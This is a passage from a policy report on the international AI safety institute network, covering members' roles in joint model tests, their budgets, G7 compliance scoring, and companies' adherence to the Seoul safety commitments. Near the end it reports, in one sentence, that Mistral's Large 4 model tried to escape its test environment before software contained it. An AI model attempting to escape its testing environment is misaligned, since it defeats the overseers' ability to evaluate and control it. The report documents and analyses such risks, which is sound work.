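| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | Led cybersecurity strand; ran tests; supplied the statistical framework |
| United States | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Absent |
| Japan | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Japanese translation and annotation; checked English annotations |
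| Australia | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | Ran cybersecurity tests; added metrics |
| France | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | New tasks and tools; ran variant tests |
| South Korea | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Ran tests with other settings and model sizes |
| EU (AI Office) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Ran cybersecurity tests |
| Canada | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Farsi translation and annotation; analysed cybersecurity transcripts |
| Kenya | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Ten new fraud tasks; Kiswahili translation and annotation |
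| Total | 22 | 8 | 13 | 14 | |

The network has ten members and has run three exercises. The United States missed one, which leaves 29 records of a member taking part in an exercise. The member's role is documented in 22 of these, including 13 in which it ran models and 8 in which it led all or part of the exercise. The other seven records are all from the pilot. If none of those seven members ran models, the share of records with model runs is 13 out of 29, or 45%. If all of them did, it is 20 out of 29, or 69%. The true share is probably close to 45%, because the pilot report credits the testing to the three leaders. Both figures assume that a member ran no models if its record describes only other work.

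The share of members that ran models rose from 3 of 10 in the pilot to 4 of 10 in February 2025 and 6 of 9 in July, but running models did not always give a member influence over the results. Every institute that led an exercise also ran models in it. In February and July, Singapore and the UK ran the main tests. Adan and colleagues classify the other six cases in which a member ran models as the member's own tests, repeats or variations.

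France, for instance, noticed that the prompt for the judge models asked them to identify the type of task, which the organisers already knew. It wrote a better prompt and tried it on a model it hosted itself. South Korea tested each of its variations five times and found that larger models generally passed more often. Singapore, which led the strand, kept both sets of results out of the headline safety findings, but the report discusses them as lessons about method.

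Adan and colleagues may have underrated the EU. Seah and colleagues describe the UK, Australia and the AI Office as running the baseline cybersecurity tests together, after which each varied different settings. The European Commission also says, in *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), that its office was one of the three members that ran those tests. Adan and colleagues' category for designing new parts includes a member's own variations, so the AI Office should arguably have one point for design, as South Korea does on similar grounds.

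### A different count, by authors

The study's appendix also uses the order of the names to estimate how many authors each member had on the two later reports. On the February 2025 report, Singapore had 12 of the 46 authors, Australia and South Korea 7 each, Japan 5, Canada, Kenya and the UK 4 each, and France 3. On the July report, Australia had the most, with 14 of 70, ahead of Singapore with 12 and the UK with 11. Canada had 9.

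The work looks much more evenly spread when measured by number of authors. Singapore and the UK hold six of the eight leading roles in the whole series, but account for only about a third of each report's authors. The number of authors is a poor measure of hours worked, as some people may have spent a few days on a translation and others months on the software. Still, it is the only published figure that resembles a staff count, and it puts Australia, which never led, near the top.

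Some of the people a member supplies may not work for its institute. In *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists five organisations that provided expertise for the July exercise: CSIRO's Data61 (part of the national science agency), the Gradient Institute, Harmony Intelligence, Mileva Security Labs and the AI institute at UNSW, a university in Sydney. It names the same five in *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), on the February exercise. Their expertise is a real contribution, but it does not prove that the government has a large testing team of its own.

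### Kenya, Canada and the reasons for a small role

Kenya's part grew in February 2025, when its staff annotated the Kiswahili responses and wrote the Kiswahili analysis. They found that the two models' results differed by up to 31 percentage points. But they had no documented say over the models, the types of harm or the scoring, and Adan and colleagues rate their independence in that exercise as "none".

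By July Kenya had designed ten tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, along with the tools for them. France was the only other non-leading member to contribute tasks, and its 13 came from an existing public benchmark. Kenya's ten made up about 6% of the total and brought some risks that Kenyan researchers considered important into a joint exercise. The Kenyan team also translated, annotated and helped to analyse the cybersecurity results, and four of its staff co-authored each report.

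Singapore ran the Kenyan tasks on its platform, and the judge models that scored them were among the least reliable in Kiswahili. Australia, France, Kenya and South Korea did not lead but made substantive design contributions in July. Of the four, only Kenya has no record of running a model.

Adan and colleagues rate Kenya's independence as "minimal". They suggest that in future each participant should lead the testing of at least one type of harm, including its scoring, and receive models and computing power directly. Each should also have written terms of access that last several years, and the right to publish separately and keep using what it helped to build. In their reading, Kenya's role in July partly met some of these conditions. It did not meet the condition on direct access, and the public record contains no terms of access.

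Canada has no documented model runs either, and a lack of money is unlikely to be the reason. Its researchers translated and annotated Cantonese and Farsi in February, then worked on Farsi again and examined cybersecurity transcripts in July. With so many specialists in language technology, Canada could plausibly have run a model. It may have taken on the languages by agreement, which would be a sensible way to share the work.

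The explanation is less obvious for Kenya. Permission from a developer was probably not the obstacle in February, because anyone could download the models. Gemma 2 is also much smaller than the model in the pilot, so it needs less hardware. The remaining explanations are a lack of computing power or staff time, or a decision to let one institute run everything on one platform. Such a decision would have made technical sense, because the pilot had shown how easily small differences between set-ups distort the results. The February summary also says that using a common framework for the cybersecurity tests saved time.

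Under a common framework, though, a team that only annotates the output gets no practice at setting up a test and cannot easily rerun it when a new model comes out. Singapore's approach makes sense if the Network's purpose is to produce one good result, but it is a slow way to get ten institutes that can each test a model.

### How far to trust the records

The reports probably favour the leaders, who ran the exercises and led the analysis. The pilot report is the most extreme case, referring to seven members with a single word. The February 2025 reports are fuller, but Adan and colleagues still grade their evidence on the US and the EU in that exercise as low.

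The sources also disagree about who led some of the tests. Vij and colleagues list only Singapore as leader of the multilingual strand, while the Network's summary also lists Japan. Adan and colleagues follow the summary. Leaving Japan out of that strand would reduce the total from eight leading roles to seven. For the July exercise, Seah and colleagues mention only Singapore and the UK as leaders, but the Australian government's page also lists Japan.

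Official summaries can get details wrong, too. UK AISI's summary says that Model F became less accurate at higher temperature settings, which make a model's output more random, and that Model E was largely unaffected. The full report has the two models the other way round. Such errors would not change who ran which tests, but they are a reason to prefer full reports where they exist.

Three researchers did the coding and settled disagreements by discussion, but they did not publish an agreement statistic. This is a small problem for simple facts, such as whether an institute ran a model. It matters more for the ratings of independence, where reasonable people could differ.

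The researchers plan to interview participants about how the institutes negotiated their roles, to find out whether members with small roles chose them. The table shows zero for both Canada and Kenya, but the causes may be quite different.

### The American absence and the 2026 guidance

Seah and colleagues list nine participants for July 2025 and do not explain why the US was missing. A month earlier, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had directed the American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to develop guidelines on the security of AI systems and help industry write voluntary standards. This new mandate may have left little room for an international exercise, though the timing alone is not proof.

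The exercise still used American work. Its cybersecurity strand used a version of Cybench, and accompanying agents, that CAISI had built and published on a public code-sharing site. The study cannot count this because the US has no record for July. It is also doubtful whether this was a real contribution in the strict sense, since CAISI may well have published the code for its own reasons rather than because of US membership in the Network.

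The US was much more active in the Network's next project, a set of written guidelines. CAISI, which is part of the US standards agency NIST, hosted the December 2025 meeting in San Diego. In February 2026 the members published a list of points they agreed on, including setting clear objectives, making results reproducible and taking different languages into account. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that this consensus reflected many of CAISI's efforts, including a draft on automated benchmark tests, and that CAISI takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

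In *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, UK AISI, as the Network's coordinator, promised to lead the work of turning this into detailed guidance later in the year. It delivered the guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), in July 2026, when the members met in Seoul. The document was published under the Network's new initials, NAAIMES, and is addressed to outside evaluators who test models for businesses and governments.

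Much of the advice is practical. Evaluators should define what they are measuring before they start. They should tune their prompts on one set of questions and keep a separate set, as a rule of thumb 20–30% of the total, for the final score. They should run a small test before a big one, keep full logs, and compare a judge model's verdicts with human verdicts on a representative sample. The disagreement rates in the joint exercises help explain the last recommendation.

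The guidance covers only automated tests that already exist. It excludes red-teaming, tests of how a model tends to behave, studies of how much a model helps a novice, and agents, even though agents were the whole subject of the July 2025 exercise. Its 27-item bibliography includes none of the three exercise reports. The members may have brought lessons from the exercises informally, but the guidance relies on other sources, above all CAISI's draft, NIST AI 800-2, to which it refers readers throughout for more detail. Its examples of testing software are Inspect, from the UK, and Moonshot, from Singapore.

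The three institutes that ran the pilot also provided much of the material for the guidance. The United States did not take part in the most recent joint test, but it may have influenced the guidance more than members that translated hundreds of tasks for that test. Adan and colleagues call writing the rules "framework authority", and a member can exercise it without running any models.

The other members' contributions are harder to identify because the document names no individual authors and does not divide the work by country. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) states that Australia contributed through its AI Safety Institute, but not how. Several members also wrote blog posts on questions that the February list had left open. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions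 in AI measurement* (2026) describes a post from Singapore on testing whole systems, one from Canada on what evaluators should publish, and one from France on what to do first when money and time are short. The Canadian post, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the innovation department ISED, lists the safety unit of the EU's AI Office as a fourth author in the series. Japan, Kenya and South Korea are not on that list, though they may have helped to draft the guidance.

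There has been no sign of a fourth joint exercise. The first three came out within eight months of each other, and Adan and colleagues, who covered everything the Network had published by October 2026, found nothing after July 2025. UK AISI announced no new test after the Seoul meeting either. The members say they plan to agree on more guidance, particularly on agents.

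## What money, staff and computing power do governments provide?

None of the texts behind the Network sets a membership fee, so each government decides what to spend on its own institute. The table lists what is on record for each member. A dash means that there is no confirmed current figure, not that the government spends nothing or keeps the figure secret.

| Member | Yearly budget | One-off or multi-year sum | Staff | Legal status |
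|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | £66m planned for 2025/26 | Additional £120m announced in October 2026 | Over 100 technical staff | Part of the science ministry; no regulatory powers |
| United States | $10m | $10m loan, spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026 | Less than a third of the UK's | Part of the Commerce Department; no law of its own yet |
| Australia | – | A$29.9m announced in November 2025 | – | Part of the industry department |
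| EU | – | – | – | Office of the European Commission; a regulator |
| Japan | – | – | – | Under the Information-technology Promotion Agency (2024) |
| Singapore | – | – | – | Built on an existing research centre (2024) |
| France | – | – | – | Run by two public research bodies (2024) |
| Canada, Kenya, South Korea | – | – | – | – |

The British figure is planned spending, which the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025) published in the first week of the financial year. The institute may have spent more or less. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column, gives larger figures, with a 2025 grant of £240 million and a yearly budget of about £66 million. The £66 million is presumably one year's share of the £240 million, which would last about three and a half years at that rate, so adding the two would count the same money twice.

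AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the £120 million is new but not how many years it covers. If it comes on top of £66 million a year, the yearly budget would rise to £106 million if the new money is spread evenly over three years, or £90 million over five.

The American body has received $10 million in each of the last three fiscal years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. IFP, a US think tank, put the body's fiscal 2026 funding at $15 million because it added half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund. That is why published comparisons with the UK differ. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) put the British institute's funding at almost six times the American figure, while Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (November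 2026) put it at about eight times. At roughly $1.33 to the pound, the British institute's £66 million is $88 million, which is 5.9 times $15 million and 8.8 times $10 million.

Several larger American sums are still proposals, because Congress has not appropriated the money. The White House requested $27 million for the body for fiscal 2027. A bill that the House science committee passed unanimously would give it a legal basis and $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks it needs closer to $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment that would have provided that amount. IFP estimated that $26 million would pay for a minimal version of its work and $84 million for everything the administration has asked it to do.

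### Staff and computing power

DSIT reported in its 2025/26 accounts that the AI Security Institute had grown to over 100 technical staff. Transformer's ratio suggests that the American body has a few dozen people. The budget is consistent with that estimate. IFP put the full cost of one technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so $10 million would pay for 28 and leave almost nothing for computing.

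Staffing may be a limit as well as money. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing that it was hard to recruit testers who could easily earn more in private companies. The body has also lacked a permanent director for months. In April the White House removed a new head, Collin Burns, after four days, and his successor resigned within months.

The table has no column for computing power because the figures would be hard to compare even if every government supplied them. An institute can own machines, rent them or borrow time on a national supercomputer that another agency pays for. DSIT's 2025/26 plan, for example, budgets for the UK's shared computing programme for AI research separately from the UK institute's £66 million, so any time the institute gets on those machines is probably an extra contribution not counted in its budget.

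IFP's rough cost model assumes that computing costs 8% as much as staff and overhead, or just under $6 million a year in the $84 million version. That share may be too low for agents, which can work on one task for hours. IFP also based its estimate partly on the staffing of existing institutes.

### What has changed since 2024

*The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 survey by the Centre for Future Generations, found £100 million in initial funding in the UK, $10 million in the US, €46.5 million in the EU, C$50 million over five years in Canada and a S$50 million set-up grant in Singapore. It could not establish how much Japan or France was spending.

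Some of this money was not new. The Commission moved the €46.5 million from existing budgets, so the EU's total spending did not grow, though the money may have been new to AI oversight. Singapore's grant dated from 2022, two years before the Seoul Statement, so the Statement cannot have caused it.

Comparisons of government funding made in 2024 depended on guesses about how many years the announced totals covered. The Center for AI Policy's *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers* (2024) tried to convert the totals to yearly amounts and judged the US amount "middling at best". It had to assume that the EU's total covered five years, which gives €9.3 million a year, about the same as the US. If the total covered two years, the EU was spending more than twice as much as the US.

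The British, American and EU bodies have since changed, so their old figures are a poor guide. The UK's institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in 2025. The US AI Safety Institute became CAISI that June, and by November 2026 it had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In June 2026, according to Transformer, the administration stopped it from publishing its model assessments. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked staff to report informally to one of its offices. Other members of the Network cannot use test results they never see, so they now get less from the same $10 million.

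Australia joined the Network in 2024 without an institute of its own. A year later, its government announced A$29.9 million for an institute that would start in early 2026, according to the blog hey.paris. The funding came after Australia joined, but the government might have set up an institute anyway.

The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2026. In 2024, the Centre for Future Generations identified it as the only body in the group with regulatory powers. Much of the office's budget now probably goes to enforcing European law, so counting the whole budget as a contribution to joint testing would exaggerate the EU's share.

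### The burden index for four members

The table gives a recent yearly budget only for the UK and the US. Yearly figures for Canada and Australia require some assumptions. Canada's 2024 plan runs to 2029, which implies about C$10 million a year if the government has kept to it. The calculation below spreads Australia's A$29.9 million over four years. It uses rounded GDP figures of $30 trillion for the US, $4 trillion for the UK, $2.3 trillion for Canada and $1.8 trillion for Australia.

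| Member | Money per year | Share of money | Share of GDP | Burden index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | $88m | 80% | 10% | 7.6 |
| Canada | $7m | 6% | 6% | 1.1 |
| Australia | $5m | 5% | 5% | 1.0 |
| United States | $10m | 9% | 79% | 0.12 |

Of the four countries, the US spends the second most in cash but by far the least relative to GDP. The UK spends about 66 times as much as the US relative to GDP, and no plausible exchange rate or rounding would reverse their order. The order of Canada and Australia is much less certain, because Australia's index would be 3.4 if it spent its whole sum in a single year.

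The result also depends on which spending is counted as the institute's. Congress gave NIST $55 million for AI research and measurement, of which the testing body got $10 million, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), a letter from members of Congress. Counting all $55 million would raise the American index to 0.45. That would be generous, since some of the work has little to do with frontier AI, and a fair comparison would also have to count spending by the other three members' standards agencies and universities.

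Government spending is another possible measure of capacity. IFP calculated that the US would have to spend $850 million a year to match the share of its budget that the UK devotes to AI evaluation. That looks high, because UK public spending is about £1.3 trillion a year and US federal spending about $7 trillion, which would make the matching sum roughly $350 million. IFP may have used a narrower definition of the British budget. Even on the lower figure, the UK spends 35 times as much as the US relative to its budget.

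A third option is to measure capacity by counting each country's Seoul signatories. Eleven of the twenty are American, one is Canadian and none is British or Australian. By that measure the US has 92% of the four countries' capacity and an index of 0.10. The UK's index is undefined because its capacity is zero. Counting signatories is a poor measure because it gives the UK no capacity even though Google DeepMind has its headquarters there.

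Despite its small budget, CAISI supplied much of the material for the Network's 2026 guidance, so the American contribution has value even with a low index. The United States is more likely unwilling than unable to pay more, given the size of its economy and the $55 million that Congress provided for AI work at NIST.

### Staff, grants and experts outside the institutes

Some contributions go through agreements between two countries. ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security* reported that the two countries have signed a memorandum of understanding under which their institutes will share findings, do joint research and exchange staff, but it did not give the number of staff or length of stay. An exchange is a real contribution when the host gets skills it lacked, and a new institute like Australia's would probably gain more from one than the UK's would. Besides paying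 a salary, the lender has to do without an experienced tester.

The UK and US also have a memorandum on sharing research and model testing. Transformer judged that the British institute had been more adept at that work. A memorandum can stay in force after cooperation under it stops, so joint output is the useful evidence that cooperation continues. For example, the two institutes tested OpenAI's o1 together before its release.

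The UK also runs a shared fund, the Alignment Project, which pays for research on making AI systems do what their operators intend. By February 2026 it had over £27 million for about 60 projects in eight countries, according to DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI pledged £5.6 million, about a fifth. Microsoft, Australia's AI Safety Institute and the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research also support the fund. It is closer to a pooled budget than anything in the Network. If the UK's contribution comes from its institute's budget, it is already counted in the £66 million.

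The International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on AI risks that grew out of the Bletchley summit, mainly requires people's time. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it, and researchers from many countries write it. The UK provides the secretariat, and the Centre for Future Generations listed the report's forerunner among the British institute's tasks in 2024. Around 30 governments, along with the EU, the OECD and the UN, have nominated experts to an advisory panel that comments on drafts. A nomination costs a government very little, and the nominee may be a professor whose university pays the salary, whereas the secretariat needs permanent staff. The list of panel countries therefore makes the work look more evenly shared than it is, much as the author lists did for the joint tests.

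### How the G7 Research Group scores AI pledges

The G7 Research Group, a network of volunteers based at the University of Toronto, has published yearly reports since 1996 on whether G7 members keep their summit promises. Its analysts pick about 20 "priority" commitments from each summit and search public documents and news for what each member did in the following year. Each member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or −1 for none, or for acting against the promise. The group averages these scores and converts them to percentages:

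percentage = (average score + 1) ÷ 2 × 100

The *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) contains the latest full set of G7 compliance scores. It assessed 20 of the summit's 148 commitments, and members averaged 80%. Two of the 20 were about AI, and both scored 88%. One was to "sustain investments" in programmes that help small businesses adopt AI, and Japan and the US got partial marks on it. The other was to use AI in energy systems, and Japan and the UK got partial marks on that. Neither concerns testing models or preventing severe harm.

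*G7 AI Governance* (Kirton, 2025) counted 47 AI commitments at the 2025 G7 summit, of which only eight acknowledged any risks, compared with 21 of 24 in 2018. Kirton, who directs the G7 Research Group, put average compliance with AI pledges at 92%, against 78% for all subjects, and concluded that governments do at home what their leaders promise together. His average is based on four assessments, with scores of 75%, 100%, 94% and 100%. At least two of those pledges were easy to keep, since they promised to "continue to explore" ways of sharing research and to "aim to rally" partners around an approach to AI. Adding the one AI pledge assessed from 2024 (94%) and the two from 2025 gives an average of 91% over seven.

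Scores are lower and vary more among members across a wider set of pledges. Scott's *G7 performance on artificial intelligence, information technology and digitalisation* gives an average score of 74% across 22 assessed commitments on digital subjects. The UK scored highest at 90%, followed by the EU at 88%, Canada at 86%, the US, France and Germany at 76%, Japan at 71% and Italy at 51%.

The rubric determines whether such scores reward statements over spending. The *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (Rudolph and MacKellar, 2025) scored members on a pledge that AI should foster "inclusiveness and equal opportunities" at work. Full marks required at least four "strong" actions, such as funding research, setting up retraining programmes or leading international initiatives. Attending meetings and voicing support counted as "weak" actions. Members could earn partial marks with one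 to three strong actions or several weak ones. Seven of the eight members got full marks, and France got partial marks.

Statements alone could therefore earn 50% but not 100%, which is a sensible limit. However, the rubric counts actions without weighing them. A government that spent a billion on a single retraining programme would get the same 50% as one whose ministers went to four conferences, and a government that ran four small pilot projects would score higher than either.

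Compliance scores for an older pledge, on development aid, did not reflect how much each country gave. In 2023 the G7 stressed the need to scale up aid and recalled the target of 0.7% of national income that some members had adopted. The *2023 G7 Hiroshima Summit Final Compliance Report* (Hazra and Bisagni, 2024) gave all eight members full marks, although Germany was the only G7 country to reach 0.7% that year and the US gave about a quarter of one percent. The scores are defensible because the leaders had promised "continued efforts" and not a specific sum.

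Funding approved before a pledge can also count towards it. *Implementing the G7 AI Adoption Roadmap*, a page from Canada's innovation department (ISED), lists "existing and planned" investments that members presented as carrying out the 2025 AI pledges. The Research Group counts only what happens after a summit, which excludes money already spent but not the next instalment of a programme approved years earlier. Such an instalment fits especially well with a promise to "sustain" investments.

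The scores do reflect some failures. The 2025 average was well below the 96% of two years earlier, and a pledge to draw up a roadmap for critical minerals markets got only 31%. A similar exercise for the AI safety commitments would need a rubric that measures how much money an institute received, how many testers it employed and how much of that was added after the government signed.

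## Have companies kept the promises they signed?

Governments mostly promised to cooperate, which is hard to measure. The companies that signed in Seoul in May 2024 each promised to publish a safety framework before the French summit, which opened on 10 February 2025, so anyone could check that day whether they had.

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, published a report card nine days after the deadline. It found that ten of the sixteen original signatories, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not publicly met every part of the promise. Six companies got an F, and Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-. The grades reflect quality as well as punctuality. Midas judged the risk thresholds vague and incomplete in every framework, including those from OpenAI and Microsoft.

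### Twenty signatures and twelve frameworks

In its December 2025 review, METR counted twelve frameworks among the twenty signatories and recorded which common elements each one contains. This makes it possible to check which frameworks include the most demanding clause of the promise, the undertaking not to develop or deploy a model whose risks the company cannot contain.

| What the company has done | Companies | Share of the 20 |
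|---|---|---|
| Signed the Seoul commitments | 20 | 100% |
| Published a safety framework | 12 | 60% |
| Set capability thresholds in it | 9 | 45% |
| Set conditions for halting deployment | 9 | 45% |
| Set conditions for halting development | 8 | 40% |
| Done all of these | 6 | 30% |

The frameworks from Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have all three elements. The other six each lack at least one. Naver and Nvidia, for example, describe conditions for a halt but set no capability thresholds, so an outsider would find it hard to know when a halt was due. Cohere's framework has none of the three. It covers malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code, which are real harms but mostly not the severe risks that the Seoul text was meant to address.

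OpenAI, for example, must add protections once a model reaches its "High" threshold for biology. As METR quotes it, that means giving novices "meaningful" help in creating a known biological threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Testers can see from this definition what to look for, but OpenAI decides how much help is meaningful.

Eight signatories had no framework of the kind they promised. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six of them: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The other two were IBM, which had published a summary of its existing governance practices, and Samsung, which had published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. Counting those two documents would raise the total to 14, or 70%.

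Nine of the eleven American signatories had published a framework, compared with three of the nine from other countries (Naver, G42 and Cohere). None of the three Chinese signatories had. Some of the eight that had not published might say that they no longer build frontier models, but they knew their position when they signed. Lack of capacity is a weak excuse for failing to publish, since METR offers a draft framework for developers below the frontier and help with writing one, though carrying out a framework takes much more work than writing it.

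Not all twelve frameworks can be attributed to the Seoul summit. Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023, eight months before the summit, and METR's original review in August 2024 covered only three policies, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At most nine frameworks could therefore have resulted from the summit. The UK government's announcement, reprinted in FE News' *Historic first as companies across the globe agree safety commitments*, said that companies would publish frameworks "where they have not done so already".

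The count for December 2026 is less certain. Mistral and Zhipu, which now uses the name Z.ai abroad, still had no framework in June. For the other six, the latest evidence is the December 2025 list. The total could therefore be anywhere from 12, if none of the six has published since, to 18, if all have. There is no sign that any of them has, so it is probably close to 12. A new framework from an American company would also be weaker evidence than before that the company was keeping its Seoul promise, because California now requires large frontier developers to publish one.

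Publishing a safety framework is weak evidence of its quality. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study by the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria. A company that matched the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median of about 18%. The study also found many commitments too vague for anyone to determine whether the company had kept them. This limits every compliance figure, because a company will appear to have kept a promise if nobody can show that it broke it.

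### What the AI Safety Index grades

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades companies on what they do as well as on what they publish. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 and gave it to seven outside reviewers, who graded the areas they knew best and could weight the indicators as they liked. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the area grades.

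| Company | Signed in Seoul | Framework in June 2026 | Grade for safety frameworks | Overall grade | Score (out of 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | B- | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | C- | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | D- | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | D | F | 0.65 |
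| DeepSeek | No | No | F | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Yes | No | F | F | 0.33 |

The index gives OpenAI a C+ in one sentence but a C in the scorecard. The C is consistent with a score just below the 2.3 needed for a C+.

The seven signatories have an average grade of 1.45, and the two non-signatories, Alibaba and DeepSeek, average 0.67. Four signatories account for the whole difference. The other three, Z.ai, xAI and Mistral, average 0.62, slightly below the non-signatories. Publishing a framework isn't enough for a good grade either. xAI has one, but the reviewers found no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision and judged the thresholds "effectively non-binding".

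Signing may have raised some grades slightly. Companies without a framework got a little credit in the index for having signed safety commitments, which one reviewer dismissed as generic. The index therefore partly measures nominal participation, which makes it a less clean test than it seems of whether companies did what they signed up to do.

The panel's outlook also affects the grades. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. A panel more sceptical of that risk would probably have graded more gently, especially on existential safety, where six of the nine companies got an F. The ranking of the companies depends less on the panel than the grades do, and facts such as whether a framework exists don't depend on it at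 all.

### Promises to pause

The index's most serious finding about promises is that four of its best-graded companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to a danger threshold.

Companies have changed their commitments to different degrees. In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which METR dates to February 2026, Anthropic replaced a commitment to pause with a commitment to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. OpenAI's framework now lets the company adjust its requirements in response to competitors' behaviour. One reviewer thought that Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had also backslid. In its older framework, which METR quoted in December 2025, Meta had promised to "stop development"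 if a model reached the critical threshold and the company could not reduce the risk.

METR counted eight companies with conditions for halting development. If the reviewers are right, four of them weakened their pledges. That leaves at most four companies (Magic, G42, Microsoft and Nvidia), or 20% of the signatories, whose pledges may still hold regardless of what rivals do. The two results are compatible because METR recorded whether a framework contained such conditions, while the reviewers judged how firm they were.

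The index gives competition as the reason. Its reviewers report that developers think strict application "is not required when competitors do not apply similar practices". Presumably, the argument is that a careful company that stops alone gives up its influence while its rivals build the same dangerous model anyway. Anthropic and OpenAI took a similar position in 2026. Both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but only if several well-resourced companies in several countries, including the US and China, stopped at the same time on verifiable terms. Neither offered to go first, and the proposals did not define what would start or end a pause.

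The Seoul text contains no exception for competition, so a company's promise to hold a model back applies whatever its rivals are doing. The argument for an exception has some force, since a pause by one company might well change little. A company could also reply that it sets the thresholds itself, and that a model adds little risk when a rival has already released an equally dangerous one. That reply may satisfy the letter of the commitment, but it defeats most of its purpose, because the companies signed together so that no one would have to stop alone. The reviewers warned that if every framework makes the same exception, each company can point to the others and none has to stop.

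Companies do sometimes hold models back. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only a handful of organisations access to its Mythos model, so that they could repair thousands of software flaws the model had found, according to *Mistral dernier d'un classement sur la gestion des risques IA*, an AFP report in La Gazette France. This was real restraint with a commercially valuable product, but Anthropic also had ordinary reasons, such as its reputation and possible liability, to avoid enabling a wave of hacking.

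### "Implemented", according to the company

A framework also has to be carried out. In its *Second key update* (2025), the International AI Safety Report described implementation as "mixed".

The AI Safety Index rates how far each signatory has carried out its framework. In June 2026, it rated Anthropic and Meta "substantially implemented", its highest rating, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI "in progress". The highest rating is based partly on companies' own answers to a survey by the institute that publishes the index.

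Six months earlier, in its winter edition, the Future of Life Institute had rated xAI "substantially implemented" based on the company's survey answer, and had called the extent of implementation at Meta and Google DeepMind unclear. xAI then skipped the summer survey and fell to "in progress", while Meta answered it and rose to the top rating. xAI's December rating is hard to reconcile with the findings of the summer reviewers, who saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team there, although xAI may have got worse in those months and Meta better.

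The winter edition listed Z.ai's framework as published, with implementation in progress, but the summer edition listed no published framework. METR's December 2025 list did not include one either, so the winter entry was probably a mistake. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies tell it and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

Five of the nine companies answered the summer survey: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai. A company that answers can earn a better rating than one that does the same work but doesn't answer. Answering is useful because it puts a statement on record that later evidence can contradict, but it contributes little compared with carrying out a framework. "Implemented" is best read as the company's own statement that it has done most of what it wrote down.

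### Mistral and Z.ai since June

Mistral came last in the index and objected to the method. It told AFP that the index penalised open-weight models and that Mistral complies with the EU's AI Act. It told Axios that because its models are open-weight, the businesses that use them can decide how to adapt them and add their own safety controls. It also argued that open models, which outsiders can examine, are a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe.

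The objection may be fair for some indicators, such as whether a company protects its safeguards from users who retrain the model. It doesn't explain why Mistral came last, because DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai also release many open-weight models and all scored higher. It also doesn't bear on the Seoul promise, because Mistral already released open-weight models when it promised to publish a framework. The case for deciding in advance which risks are intolerable is arguably stronger for such a company, because it cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

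Mistral's conduct in autumn 2026 was better than its grade suggests. In October it announced Large 4, its most capable model, and waited three weeks before releasing the weights. Meanwhile, some cybersecurity experts and state authorities could test a version with fewer safety barriers, according to *France's Mistral announces new AI model*, a Reuters report carried by CNA. A Mistral vice president told Reuters that the model had tried to escape its test environment and that software had contained the attempts. When it released the weights, Mistral reported that the model refused 96.6% of malicious cyber requests on average, against 87% for Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on the same tests.

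A refusal rate is useful evidence about the model as Mistral shipped it. It can't replace a threshold, because it doesn't show what the model could do for an attacker who removed the safeguards, or what result would have stopped the release.

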